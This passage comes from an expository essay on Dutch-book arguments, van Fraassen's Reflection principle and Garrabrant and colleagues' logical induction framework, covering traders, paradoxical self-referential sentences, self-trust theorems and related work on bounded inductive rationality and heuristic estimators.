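The non-introspective person could also satisfy Reflection by ignoring the news when the coin lands heads and staying at 0.5 whatever happens, but that would be worse for her. Suppose someone offers her, for $0.80 tomorrow, a bet that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If she uses the news, she will buy the bet only if the coin landed heads, and make $0.20. If she ignores the news, she will never buy it. Zollman and Dorst conclude that she should infer tails if she can, but that if she can't, violating Reflection may be the better of two bad options.

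### Noisy actions

All of this assumes that Ana acts exactly on her credences and knows that she does. As Zollman and Dorst point out, that is almost as good as having a brain scanner that reports her credences. She can learn about them just by seeing what she chooses. Anyone who thinks that people can keep violating Reflection for long must therefore think that the link between credence and action is unreliable.

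Psychologists have models of such unreliability. In one, a person with credence 0.6 in rain imagines a handful of possible tomorrows, each with a 0.6 chance of being wet, and acts on the proportion that are wet. If she imagines ten, she will act as though her credence were 0.7 about 21 per cent of the time. Someone whose credence was 0.7 would do so about 27 per cent of the time. So she learns very little about whether her credence is 0.6 or 0.7 from seeing herself act on 0.7.

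This also bears on van Fraassen's complaint that a person who doesn't know her own credences could say "rain is 40 per cent likely, but I have no idea how likely I think it is". The remark is absurd if she knows that its first half expresses her credence accurately, but there is nothing odd about it if 40 per cent is only her best guess at her credence.

But noise is also a problem for the bookie. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails is clearly incoherent, yet if her actions are noisy she will sometimes refuse one of his bets, so her loss is no longer certain. Zollman and Dorst suggest judging her by her underlying credences and ignoring the noise. They then have to say how much the bookie may learn from her actions. If he may learn nothing, only fixed-option books count, and the non-introspective person is coherent. They worry that this choice is cherry-picked, and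 they leave the question open.

Their general rule is looser than Lewis's limit in that the bookie may use any evidence Ana has, even if she has neglected it, such as a coin lying heads up in front of her. It is stricter in that he must also share any limits on her thinking that we don't want to count as irrational. For example, if she can't solve NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method, losing money to a bookie who could solve them wouldn't show that she is irrational.

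## Replacing the bookie with an efficiently computable trader

People can be unsure about arithmetic as well as about horses, the weather and their own credences. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 as an example. Ana hasn't worked out the digit, so her credence in the claim is 0.1. This breaks the laws of probability whatever the digit is, because the claim is true in every possible world or in none, so the laws require a credence of 1 or 0.

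A bookie with a computer can look the digit up. If it is a 7, he pays Ana $0.10 for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7, and she loses $0.90. If it isn't, he sells her the same bet for $0.10, and she loses the $0.10. Her loss is guaranteed because the digit is the same in every possible world, but nobody would call her irrational for not having computed π to 87,653 places.

### How much logic the bookie may know

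The usual betting argument for the laws of probability makes no allowance for limits on a reasoner's logical ability. Eells pointed out in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) that the bookie needs no more factual knowledge than his victim but can have any amount of logical and mathematical skill. A reasoner must therefore know every logical truth to be safe from him.

Ian Hacking's 1967 remedy was to treat logical knowledge like any other knowledge and let the bookie have only as much of it as the reasoner has. In his strict sense of "know", someone can know one claim, know that it implies a second, and know that the inference is valid, yet not know the second claim because she has never put the pieces together. By this standard Ana is safe with her 0.1, since the bookie doesn't know the digit either.

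Eells thought this standard was too lenient because it only requires a person not to know that she is incoherent. If Ana has never compared her three prices at the horse race, Hacking's bookie hasn't either, so he can't exploit the mismatch.

Eells also objected to Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal, which required certainty about logical truths that depend only on words like "and", "or" and "not", and let people doubt the rest. Some of the truths it required people to accept are too long for anyone to recognize, and it allowed doubt about "everything that is red is red". Eells concluded that the boundary between the logical facts a rational person must see and those she may miss should depend on their complexity. He also suggested that rationality might come in degrees, according to where a person's boundary lies, but he did not try to construct a measure of complexity.

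Garrabrant and his co-authors, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, limited the bookie instead of sorting the facts. They required a reasoner to be safe from every betting strategy that a computer can work out quickly enough.

### The market and the proofs

The reasoner in their theory posts prices every day, as Ana does. A *market* is a sequence of daily price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, … that a single computer program can produce. Each list gives every sentence of some formal language a price between 0 and 1, and a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true.

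A *deductive process*, which is a program that publishes a growing list of sentences, settles the bets. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every sentence with a proof of at most n characters from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. The process is reliable but slow, so the reasoner must set sensible prices before the proofs arrive.

Until then, the theory values shares using *worlds*, which here are ways of labelling every sentence true or false. A world is plausible on day n if it labels everything published so far as true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Before the process has settled the digit of π, some plausible worlds have a 7 in that place and others don't. Later proofs rule out the wrong ones.

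Because the market is a program, the sentence "the price of A on day 100 will be above 50 cents" is a claim about what a program will output. It has its own row in the spreadsheet, and the deductive process eventually proves or refutes it. One problem with the bets against gloomy Ana was who could establish her evening credence. Here a proof establishes whether the price was above 50 cents, though perhaps long after day 100.

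### Traders

A *trader* supplies a trading strategy for each day, which lists sentences and gives a formula for the number of shares of each to buy, with a negative number meaning a sale. The formula can use any prices up to and including that day's. For example, a trader might subtract the price of a sentence A from the price of "not not A", buy that many shares of A and sell the same number of shares of "not not A". If the prices are $0.40 and $0.50, it buys a tenth of a share of A for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not A" for 5 cents. The two holdings cancel out, so the trader keeps a cent. All trades take place at the reasoner's own prices, so each one looks fair to the reasoner, as the bookie's bets did to Ana.

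The formulas must be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the prices makes only a small change in the order. Without this rule, some traders would be unbeatable. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". At a price of 40 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1, while at 60 cents it is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader who buys one share when the price is below 50 cents, and otherwise sells one, makes money at every possible price. If the trader must reduce its order smoothly from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which it does nothing, and the market can choose that price. In effect, traders see prices only to a finite precision.

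A trader is *efficiently computable* if some program can write out its strategy for day n in a number of steps that is at most a polynomial in n, such as n² or 1,000n⁵. Each trader can have its own polynomial. The program only writes the formulas, and the market fills in the prices, so a trader can react to today's prices without calculating them.

### Unlimited gains at limited risk

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, the deductive process publishes a proof on day 4, and a trader buys one share a day. By day 3 the trader has spent $1.50 on three shares, so it is down $1.50 in the worst plausible world and up $1.50 in the best. From day 4 the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader has made 50 cents on each share. It will be up $50 by day 100, and its gains will grow without limit, although it never risked more than $1.50.

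A trader *exploits* a market if its net worth, measured on every day and in every world plausible on that day, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

The limit on losses is essential. A trader who buys a share a day in an undecided sentence might gain without limit, but might also lose without limit, so the possible gain doesn't show that anything is wrong with the prices.

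Unlike a Dutch book, exploitation neither requires a sure loss nor follows from one. Ana's sure loss of 20 cents at the horse race wouldn't count, and neither would a million such losses if she then corrected her prices. A logical inductor can therefore post absurd prices for any finite number of days. The trader's gain doesn't have to be certain either. Suppose A can be neither proved nor refuted, and its price starts at 50 cents and halves every day. Someone who buys a share every day never spends more than $1 in total, but holds n shares by day n and would be worth almost $n if A were true. That trader exploits the market, even though no proof will ever force anyone to pay out, and shows that the reasoner had no reason to be so confident that A was false.

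The definition also covers a case closer to the horse race. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader spends $5 on ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each. Once the deductive process has published "A or B", at least one set of shares is worth $10 in every plausible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the market kept offering those prices, the trader could exploit it by continuing to buy.

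As an example of what the criterion demands of a reasoner, suppose a program takes a number and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but runs so slowly that nobody will see its output for large numbers until the distant future. Suppose also that no single proof covers all the numbers. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, however long it takes to verify. A trader could buy a share in such a sentence whenever its price was well below $1, wait for the proof, and repeat. A logical inductor can't let a trader profit this way forever, so it must learn the pattern and, by day n, assign the nth sentence a price close to $1. The same paper compares this to G. H. Hardy's attitude to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who produced theorems without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before checking it.

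### What a trader knows

The definition gives the trader only the prices to date, not the sentences proved so far. But the trader can run the deductive process itself, a little further each day, so it eventually finds every proved sentence. It can also do any calculation that fits within its polynomial time limit.

Some traders have more information than this, because a programmer can write any finite number of facts into a trader's program. One possible trader's program contains the 87,653rd digit of π, and a logical inductor must not be exploitable by that trader either. So Lewis's rule that the bookie may know no more than his victim doesn't hold here. But the extra information can earn the trader only a limited amount unless the market keeps the wrong price forever, even after a proof of the correct digit is published.

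Lewis's critics asked how the bookie could know in advance which way a person would depart from conditionalization. A trader can contain the market's own program, which completely describes how the reasoner will change its prices, so the trader needs only enough time to run it.

| Opponent | Knowledge of the reasoner's later prices | Knowledge of logic |
|---|---|---|
| Bookie at the horse race | None | Unlimited |
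| Bookie who meets Hacking's standard | None | What the reasoner knows |
| Christensen's prescient bookie | Complete | Unlimited |
| Efficiently computable trader | What it can compute in time | What it can compute in time, and any finite number of facts written into its program |
| Trader with no time limit | Complete | Everything provable |

### Simulation as clairvoyance

Christensen's prescient bookie knew in the morning what Ana's price would be that evening, so she could protect herself only by never changing it. Nobody explained how he knew, and predicting a person's prices this way would take something like magic, but a market's future prices can be computed. The price of A next Friday is the output of a program that already exists, so a trader with enough time can run the program on Monday to find Friday's price. If the price is going to rise from 10 cents to $1 because the market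 will have finished calculating a digit of π by then, the trader buys on Monday and sells on Friday. There are infinitely many digits, so the trader can repeat this without end.

For every market that prices the sentences of Peano arithmetic, there is a computable trader that exploits it, assuming that the axioms are consistent and that the deductive process eventually settles every sentence they prove or refute.

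The proof starts with a sentence like the paradoxical one above. Kurt Gödel's method of making sentences refer to themselves supplies, for each day n, a sentence Gₙ that is provably equivalent to

"the price of Gₙ on day n is at most 50 cents".

The price is the output of a program that always stops, so one can prove or refute Gₙ by following the program step by step. If the price is 50 cents or less, Gₙ is provable, and a share worth $1 is on sale for at most 50 cents. If the price is more than 50 cents, Gₙ is refutable, and the market will pay more than 50 cents for a worthless share. So every day the market misprices at least one sentence in one of these two ways.

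The trader proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the market's program to find the day's prices. It then goes through all possible proofs in order until it comes to one that proves a sentence priced at 50 cents or less, or refutes a sentence priced at 50 cents or more. The search must end, because Gₙ is always there to be found.
2. It buys one share of the sentence if it has found a proof, and sells one share if it has found a refutation.
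3. It places no more orders until the deductive process has settled that sentence. Then it returns to the first step.

The trader never has more than one unsettled position. If it bought, it paid at most 50 cents. If it sold, it received at least 50 cents and might owe $1. In both cases it risks at most 50 cents, so its net worth never falls below −$0.50. Every settled position adds at least 50 cents, and there is no limit to how many will settle, so its profit grows without limit. The trader therefore exploits the market.

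The continuity rule doesn't hinder this trader. Its order on a given day is either "buy one share" or "sell one share", and an order that doesn't depend on the prices is continuous. The trader doesn't need a formula that reacts to the price of Gₙ because it has already worked out what the price will be.

An efficiently computable trader can't do this if the market takes too long to run. It can still write a formula that refers to the price of Gₙ, but the formula has to be continuous, so the market can choose a price extremely close to 50 cents at which the trader buys or sells almost nothing.

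### Building a market that resists

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their program combines all the efficiently computable traders into a single trading firm and sets prices each day at which the firm can't make a significant profit.

To combine the traders, the program first has to list them. It can't determine by inspection whether an arbitrary program will finish in polynomial time, so it lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and runs each program for only as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, it counts as not trading that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list. The kth trader on the list starts trading on day k, so the firm has finitely many members on any given day.

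Some of these traders take large risks, and their losses could cancel out another's gains. The program therefore gives each trader a budget. If the budget is $5, the program scales down any order that could put the trader more than $5 in debt in some plausible world. Nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader will need to risk, so the firm includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget from $1 up. It multiplies the orders of the kth trader with a budget of $b by 2^(−k−b), which ensures that all the copies together never lose more than $2.

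The program then has to find prices that suit the firm's orders. Suppose a single sentence has price p, and one trader orders 10 × (0.3 − p) shares while another orders 5 × (0.6 − p). Their total order is 6 − 15p shares, which is zero when p is 0.4. At that price the first trader sells one share and the second buys one. They are in effect betting with each other, so the market has nothing at stake.

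With many sentences this is harder, because the order for one can depend on the price of another. Suppose we adjust a list of prices by adding to each price the number of shares the firm would order at those prices, then moving any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. This rule turns any list of prices into a list of prices, and it is continuous because the traders' formulas are continuous. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it therefore leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices, the firm can only be buying at $1 or selling at $0, if it orders anything, and nobody can profit from either.

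The exact solution may include prices that aren't fractions, so the program tries lists of fractions until it finds one on which the firm's trades for day n can't gain more than 2^(−n) dollars in any world. These gains total at most $1 over all days.

So the firm never gains more than $1, and the other members never lose more than $2 between them. This means the kth trader with a budget of $b can never make more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. A trader that exploited the market would stay within some budget and break this limit, so no such trader is on the list. But the limit can be very high, such as about $3.1 million for the tenth trader with a budget of $10.

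The reasoner in this construction has the advantage that Christensen gave the bookie. It reads the traders' formulas before it posts its prices, so it knows how they would trade at any prices it might choose.

### The cost of resisting

This takes a great deal of computing. On day n the program runs n traders, some of which have enormous polynomials, and then checks successive lists of prices against every way the sentences involved could be true or false. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time, since it depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and the fractions. They describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical.

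A better design could save some of this time, but no logical inductor for Peano arithmetic can run in polynomial time. If one did, an efficiently computable trader could calculate the price of Gₙ on day n and decide whether to buy or sell without searching for proofs. It could run the deductive process a little further each day to check whether its last position had been settled. It might wait a long time between trades, but it would make at least 50 cents on each one and could keep trading forever. So a reasoner who is safe from all efficiently computable traders must be able to compute for longer than any of them.

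There is also no general way to calculate how long the reasoner needs to learn something. The price of each theorem approaches $1, but no program can calculate, for every theorem and every level below $1 (such as 99 cents), a day after which the theorem's price will stay above that level. With such a program, one could decide whether any given sentence was provable by searching for a proof while also checking whether the price was ever at or below a level after the day calculated for it. One of these searches would have to succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. But no program can decide which sentences are provable in Peano arithmetic.

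### Other classes of trader

The construction does not depend on limiting traders to polynomial time specifically. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a stricter limit, such as about n² steps, would give "dumber" inductors that run faster, and that a looser limit would give smarter inductors that run more slowly. They chose polynomial time because it has convenient mathematical properties. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the paper, also describes the choice as not crucial to the definition.

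The construction requires a program that lists the traders and is certain to finish running each one, so it can't be extended to all computable traders. If a program could list all of them without including any strategy that never finishes, the same method would produce a market that none of them could exploit, and the argument from Gₙ shows that no such market exists.

The polynomial limit is also a poor guide to what is feasible in practice. A trader that takes n^1000 steps on day n counts as efficient, while one that takes 2^(n/1,000,000) steps does not. On day one million, the first needs 10^6000 steps, far more than any physical computer could carry out, and the second needs two. The second becomes slower only after tens of billions of days.

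If the choice of trader class is partly a matter of convenience, then being a logical inductor can't be the single standard that separates rational from irrational reasoners. The criterion fits better with Eells's other suggestion, that rationality comes in degrees. Withstanding every polynomial-time trader is a higher standard than withstanding every trader limited to n² steps. There is no highest standard that a computable reasoner can meet, because every such reasoner can be exploited by some trader with more computing time.

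## Which self-trust principles change when the exploiter is bounded

The bookie who enforces Reflection must know Ana's exact evening credence. An efficiently computable trader can't react to exact prices, and a single sure loss doesn't count as exploitation. Such a trader therefore enforces a weaker principle than Reflection, though Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this still requires a good deal of self-trust.

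Their theorems compare the prices on day n with those on a later day f(n), such as 2n or 2ⁿ. The function f, which they call a deferral function, must be computable in time polynomial in f(n). As before, P stands for present prices, here those of day n, and P′ for the later ones. E stands for the expected value of a quantity at day n's prices. The sentence A can differ from day to day, but some program must be able to write out day n's sentence in time polynomial in n.

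### The average survives

The expectation form of Reflection holds approximately:

E[P′(A)] ≈ P(A).

The gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows.

Shares pay out on sentences, so the market can value a later price using a bundle of sentences such as "the price of A on day 200 will be above 0", "above 10 cents", "above 20 cents" and so on up to 90 cents. If the price turns out to be 63 cents, a tenth of a share in each sentence pays 70 cents in total. Smaller steps between the thresholds give a closer match. The cost of the bundle today is the expected later price.

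Suppose that on day 100 a share of A costs 50 cents and the bundle costs 60. A trader buys the share and sells the bundle. On day 200 it sells the share at that day's price, which is almost exactly what it will owe on the bundle. It keeps about 10 cents without forecasting anything. If gaps like this kept appearing, its gains would have no limit.

### Why the equals sign has to go

Christensen's spiked-drink case used the claim "I have no credence above 0.90" to make Reflection conflict with the laws of probability. Ana, the person in the case, could avoid the conflict by refusing to believe that anyone had drugged her. A market can't avoid it this way, because for every day arithmetic contains a similar sentence about the market's own prices.

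The method that supplied the sentences Gₙ also supplies, for each day m, a sentence Xₘ that is provably equivalent to

"the price of Xₘ on day m will be below 50 cents".

Suppose it is day 100 and the sentence is X₂₀₀. If its price on day 200 will be 49.9 cents, X₂₀₀ is true, so its price today conditional on that should be $1, but Reflection requires 49.9 cents. If the later price will be 50.1 cents, X₂₀₀ is false, so the conditional price should be 0, but Reflection requires 50.1 cents. The conditional price has to be $1 for any later price below 50 cents and 0 for any later price of 50 cents or more, so Reflection fails at every later price that the reasoner thinks possible.

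The expectation form can still hold. If the two later prices are equally likely, the expected later price is 50 cents, which matches the sentence's 50% chance of being true. As with the prankster, the average is right but every conditional credence is wrong, though Ana could avoid the prankster.

By the Paradox Resistance theorem, a logical inductor's price for Xₘ on day m approaches 50 cents as m grows. If the price were 45 cents or less on infinitely many days, a trader could keep buying shares that would turn out to be worth $1. If it were 55 cents or more on infinitely many days, a trader could keep selling shares that would turn out to be worthless. If the sentences use a different threshold, strictly between $0 and $1, the price approaches that threshold instead. Once the deductive process has worked out what the price was on day m, the price of Xₘ moves to $0 or $1 and stays near it.

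A bookie who could respond to exact prices could still make large profits here. On day m he would buy if the price was 49.9 cents and sell if it was 50.1, gaining about 50 cents every time. The continuity rule forbids traders from switching so suddenly. Exact Reflection fails because of this rule, and the limit on traders' computing time has little to do with it.

### A softened threshold

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the supposition "the later price is r" with a weight, w, that varies smoothly with the later price. Their main result about it is that

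E[A × w] ≈ E[P′(A) × w],

where A counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. With w fixed at 1 this is the expectation form. Other choices of w test the market's trust in particular ranges of later prices.

Let w be 0 when the later price is at or below some threshold p, and let it rise in a straight line to 1 at a slightly higher price. Whenever w isn't zero, P′(A) is above p, so P′(A) × w is never less than p × w. Therefore, apart from a shortfall that vanishes as n grows,

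E[A × w] ≥ p × E[w].

This is the Self-Trust theorem. Dividing by E[w] shows that the present price should be at least about p, supposing, in this blurred sense, that the later price will be above p. The division is informative only if the chance of a later price above p doesn't shrink to zero.

The paradoxical sentence shows the effect of blurring the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 cents and the later price is again equally likely to be 49.9 or 50.1 cents. With a sharp threshold, w is 0 at 49.9 cents and 1 at 50.1 cents. The sentence is false whenever w is 1, so E[A × w] is 0, while p × E[w] is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and this shortfall would never go away. If w instead rises from 0 at 50 cents to 1 at 60 cents, it is 0.01 at 50.1 cents, and the shortfall is 0.0025. The shortfall goes to zero as the later price gets closer to 50 cents.

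One can also choose a narrow hump centred on some price r. Then the present price, conditional on the later price being near r, must also be near r. For non-paradoxical sentences, this is very close to what van Fraassen asked for. This condition rules out a market that permanently expects to become sure of the opposite of the truth, which the expectation form alone does not.

### Knowing one's own prices

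Reflection's bets depend on somebody knowing Ana's credence, and Rescorla denied that she always knows it herself. A logical inductor learns its own prices, but only with a similar imprecision. According to the Introspection theorem, if today's price of A is comfortably between 50 and 60 cents, the sentence "today's price of A is between 50 and 60 cents" must come to have a price near $1, and if today's price is comfortably outside that range, the sentence must come to have a price near 0. The theorem doesn't cover prices too close to 50 or 60 cents, though this margin can shrink to zero over time.

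The paradoxical sentences show why there has to be an edge. If Xₘ costs 49.9 cents on day m, the claim that its price is below 50 cents is true. But that claim is provably equivalent to Xₘ, so it must also cost about 50 cents. The market can therefore assign a probability near 1 to the price being between 49 and 51 cents, but only about 1/2 to its being below 50 cents.

Uchii's bet against people who are unsure of their own credences failed because the bookie had to know something that Ana didn't. That objection applies less directly to a trader, because its formula contains the price of A as a variable. The formula can include an instruction such as "if A costs about 55 cents and the claim that it costs 50 to 60 is cheap, buy the claim". This wins whatever the price is, and the market calculates both prices together before posting either. But someone like Rescorla could fairly reply that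 people don't have a list of their own credences to consult, while the criterion holds a reasoner responsible for everything a fast program could work out from her posted prices.

### A few bad days

Van Fraassen's principle applies to each claim on each occasion. If Ana violates it this morning, she will have lost $2 by tonight. But the theorems about markets apply only to infinite sequences, and only in the limit.

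The logical induction criterion guarantees little about any given day, as Garrabrant and colleagues show with a result they call Closure under Finite Perturbations. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. In their example, somebody ruins a logical inductor's beliefs on day 23, for instance by setting every price to 0, and the market is still a logical inductor. So on day 22 it may expect anything about the next day's prices without violating the criterion.

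Polynomial-time traders also can't check every sentence, because the number of sentences with n characters grows exponentially with n. The market could misjudge its own later price for one long sentence each day without violating the theorems, as long as no efficient program could tell which sentence it was.

If LSQ distorts a logical inductor's prices on only finitely many days, the market is still a logical inductor, but the theorems don't constrain its prices on those days. If LSQ sets all the prices to 0 on every hundredth day, a trader can keep collecting free shares in "1 + 1 = 2" forever, so the market is not a logical inductor and the theorems don't apply to it. Either way, the theorems don't imply that a sober reasoner should believe today what the drug will make her believe tomorrow.

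"The price of A on day 200" refers to the output of a certain program. If a hardware fault makes the screen show a different number that day, the number shown is not the price. The theorems do not require trust in the screen.

A logical inductor can learn about a faulty machine as it does about any other program. Suppose an efficient program prints a sentence each day with "99 cents" next to it, and one in ten of these sentences is true, in no pattern that an efficient trader could detect. By a theorem about sequences that look random, the logical inductor learns to price the sentences at about 10 cents. In Briggs's terms, the program's figure of 0.99 is too high by 0.89, and the logical inductor has learned the size of this distortion from experience.

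Briggs's Qualified Reflection applies to a reasoner who is *certain* that she will conditionalize on true evidence. The theorems about markets don't require such certainty. If the whole sequence of prices in fact withstands the traders, self-trust follows, whether or not the market can prove that it will withstand them. This makes the criterion stricter than Briggs's in one respect. Briggs finds no fault with a person who always conditionalizes but keeps suspecting that she won't, whereas a market that distrusted its later prices forever, without reason, would lose money to the trader who buys the share and sells the bundle.

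### Which day's prices are at fault

If today's price is 50 cents, the expected later price is 60, and such gaps keep recurring, something is wrong. Van Fraassen's argument faulted Ana's morning attitude, although the evening made her gloomy. Christensen thought that neither the morning Ana nor the evening Ana need be at fault.

With sentences that the deductive process eventually settles, one can do better than this by splitting the trade among three traders. One buys A today for 50 cents and holds it until a proof or refutation arrives. Another sells the 60-cent bundle and waits to learn what the later price was. The remaining trader sells A on the later day, at that day's price, and also waits for a proof. If T is the proportion of these sentences that are true and L is the average later price in dollars, their average gains are

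(T − 0.5) + (0.6 − L) + (L − T) = 0.1.

The total is always 10 cents, so at least one of the three must be making money, and which one it is depends on what was wrong:

| Sentences that prove true | Average later price | Trader who gains | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 cents | Buyer of A today | Today's price of A |
| 50% | 50 cents | Seller of the bundle | Today's forecast of the later price |
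| 50% | 60 cents | Seller of A on the later day | The later price |

Gloomy Ana's case resembles the last row. If it rains after only a quarter of the evenings on which she says 0.5, then a trader who sells her bets on rain on those evenings gains 25 cents per dollar on average, and her morning opinion was right. We can learn this from a long record but not from a single sure loss of $2, which would be the same if her evening opinion were the right one. Because the trader profits directly from her evening errors, a reasoner who is safe from such traders can't have a later self who deserves permanent distrust.

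This doesn't work for sentences that nobody can ever prove or refute. None of the three traders can collect on a share of A, and the only safe way to profit is to buy on one day and sell on another. This brings back Christensen's question. If Ana and Ben were two markets, a trader might repeatedly buy a share from one for 50 cents and sell it to the other for 75. The definition of exploitation doesn't count this against either of them, because it adds up a trader's dealings with only one market. But it does add up dealings with that market on different days. The definition includes no reason for this, and someone who doubts that beliefs at different times have to agree will want one.

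### Trusting the limit

A reasoner who trusts her later opinions because they are better informed should presumably place the most trust in the opinions she would reach if she could think forever. In a logical inductor, the price of every sentence approaches a limit. That limit is $1 if the sentence is provable and $0 if it is refutable, so for these sentences the limiting price matches the truth.

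The results about later days don't carry over to the limiting price. The deductive process can find the price on day 200 by running the market's program for 200 days, but no finite run establishes the limit. A bundle of bets on the limiting price might therefore never pay out, and the trader has no day on which to match it against a sale of A.

Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether some logical inductor for Peano arithmetic trusts its limit anyway. He wanted one that meets two conditions for every sentence A:

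- Peano arithmetic proves that A's limiting price exists and lies between 0 and 1.
- The expected limiting price of A gets ever closer to the current price of A.

The first condition doesn't hold automatically, because the usual proof that prices settle down assumes that the axioms are consistent, and Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Garrabrant's easy fix is to add a clause to the program that sets all prices to 0 forever if the program ever finds a contradiction among the published sentences. Peano arithmetic can then prove that a limit exists whether or not the program finds a contradiction. The axioms are in fact consistent, so the clause never takes effect.

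But this market fails the second condition, even for a trivial truth such as "1 + 1 = 2". The current price of that sentence approaches $1. Peano arithmetic can prove only that its limiting price is $1 if the axioms are consistent and 0 if they are not, so the expected limiting price is the price of "the axioms are consistent". A logical inductor never becomes certain of something its axioms can't prove. If that price settles at, say, 95 cents, a gap of 5 cents will remain forever. The clause is like a pill that the reasoner will never take but can't prove she will never take. No proof will ever rule out the clause taking effect, so a trader who buys bets on the limiting price at 95 cents and sells "1 + 1 = 2" at $1 can never close its position.

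Garrabrant didn't know whether a better construction exists, and said he hadn't thought about the question for long. He suggested looking at a market that accepts a new axiom only if it doesn't contradict the earlier ones, so that Peano arithmetic could prove that the market was sensible about *some* consistent theory. In the comments, a reader proposed a similar construction with a proof that it worked, then marked a step of the proof as false and wrote that the construction seemed to be broken. Garrabrant also asked whether the trust of such a market, if one exists, would extend from the average to something like the softened threshold.

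### Critics with other limits

The traders are limited in what they can see and how long they can compute. One can instead limit what the exploiter knows about how the reasoner changes her mind. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, a self-described radical probabilist, thought that people often learn things without becoming certain of anything. Someone who looks at a piece of cloth in poor light may raise her probability that it is red from 0.3 to 0.8, yet be unable to name any fact that she is now sure of. She has nothing to conditionalize on, and nobody, including her, knows beforehand what her new probability will be.

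A bookie who doesn't know how an agent will respond to new evidence can't use a strategy like Lewis's against her. But he can still sell her a bet that pays whatever her later credence turns out to be, at a price equal to her expected later credence, and match it against an ordinary bet on the claim. He can also use the three bets against violations of Reflection, which never required knowing her update rule. So this kind of ignorance removes the argument for conditionalization but not the arguments for the two forms of self-trust. It doesn't protect a market, since a trader can contain the market's whole program.

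Avoiding exploitation by efficient traders also requires something that neither principle of self-trust includes. Suppose Ana is certain that a coin lands heads either a third of the time or two-thirds of the time, and gives each possibility a credence of ½. She conditionalizes on every toss and satisfies Reflection perfectly. In fact the coin is fair. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are level, her credence in "two-thirds" returns to ½, and one more toss takes it to ⅓ or ⅔. It is practically certain to keep returning to both values forever. A trader can buy a $1 bet on "two-thirds" from her at 33 cents, sell it back when her price reaches 67 cents, and repeat, never risking more than 33 cents. Ana thinks each trade is fair because she gives no credence to the coin being unbiased. So a person can trust her later beliefs completely and still be open to unlimited loss.

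*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) replaces the trader with an adviser. Its agent faces a series of decisions, and each time it picks an option and estimates the reward. The advisers, called hypotheses, are efficiently computable programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent's estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and the total by which rewards fall short of promises in those tests must grow without limit.

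Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. The first always pays 50 cents. The second would pay $1 if the agent picks the first, but pays nothing if the agent picks the second. If the agent could work out in advance that it would take the first option, it would do better to take the second, and vice versa. This is the paradoxical sentence in the form of a decision. A hypothesis that always recommends the first option and predicts a payoff of 50 cents is always correct, so the agent's own estimate can fall below 50 cents only finitely often. Since the agent's estimates must also not be too high, it must earn 50 cents on average, which it can do only by taking the first option almost every time.

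Oesterheld and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that their agents avoid Dutch books in the limit. If refusing the bookie guarantees a certain amount, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that amount. The agent learns from experience to do what Levi advised Ana to do, and this would work for her without making her credences coherent. She would also learn to refuse the evening bets that her gloom makes attractive, if refusing them paid better. But the paper doesn't prove that today's estimate should match a later one, and it leaves open whether stronger requirements could produce the kind of coherence that logical inductors have. Like a logical inductor, the agent must be able to compute for longer than the programs it deals with, though here the extra factor can grow arbitrarily slowly.

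In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) consider a program that has no opponent and estimates a mathematical quantity from whatever arguments it receives. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, the best guess is 4.5 for each and 90 for the sum. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 returns it to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, which is correct.

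They propose that such a program should not be able to predict its own errors. In particular, its present estimate should equal its expectation of the estimate it would give after seeing more arguments. If its estimate is 90 before it sees any proofs, the estimate it expects to give after seeing the first should also be 90. They call this property iterated estimation. It is the expectation form of Reflection, with arguments in place of days.

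They also propose a stronger property, error orthogonality, which requires the error in an estimate to be uncorrelated with any estimate the program makes from the same arguments or fewer. The prankster example shows the difference. Ana's errors at noon, measured as truth minus credence in heads, are −1 when she is sure of heads and +1 when she is sure of tails. They average to zero, so she passes the test of iterated estimation. But the errors multiplied by the noon credences are −1 and 0, which average to −0.5 instead of zero, so she fails error orthogonality.

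| Critic | What the critic may know or use | Self-trust that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Bookie who doesn't know how she will update | Her prices today, and her exact price later | Reflection, and so the expectation form |
| Efficiently computable trader | What it can compute in time, and prices seen with a blur | The expectation form and a softened Reflection, for efficiently written sequences, in the limit |
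| Efficiently computable hypothesis | What it can compute in time | None proved; estimates of reward are not too high on average |
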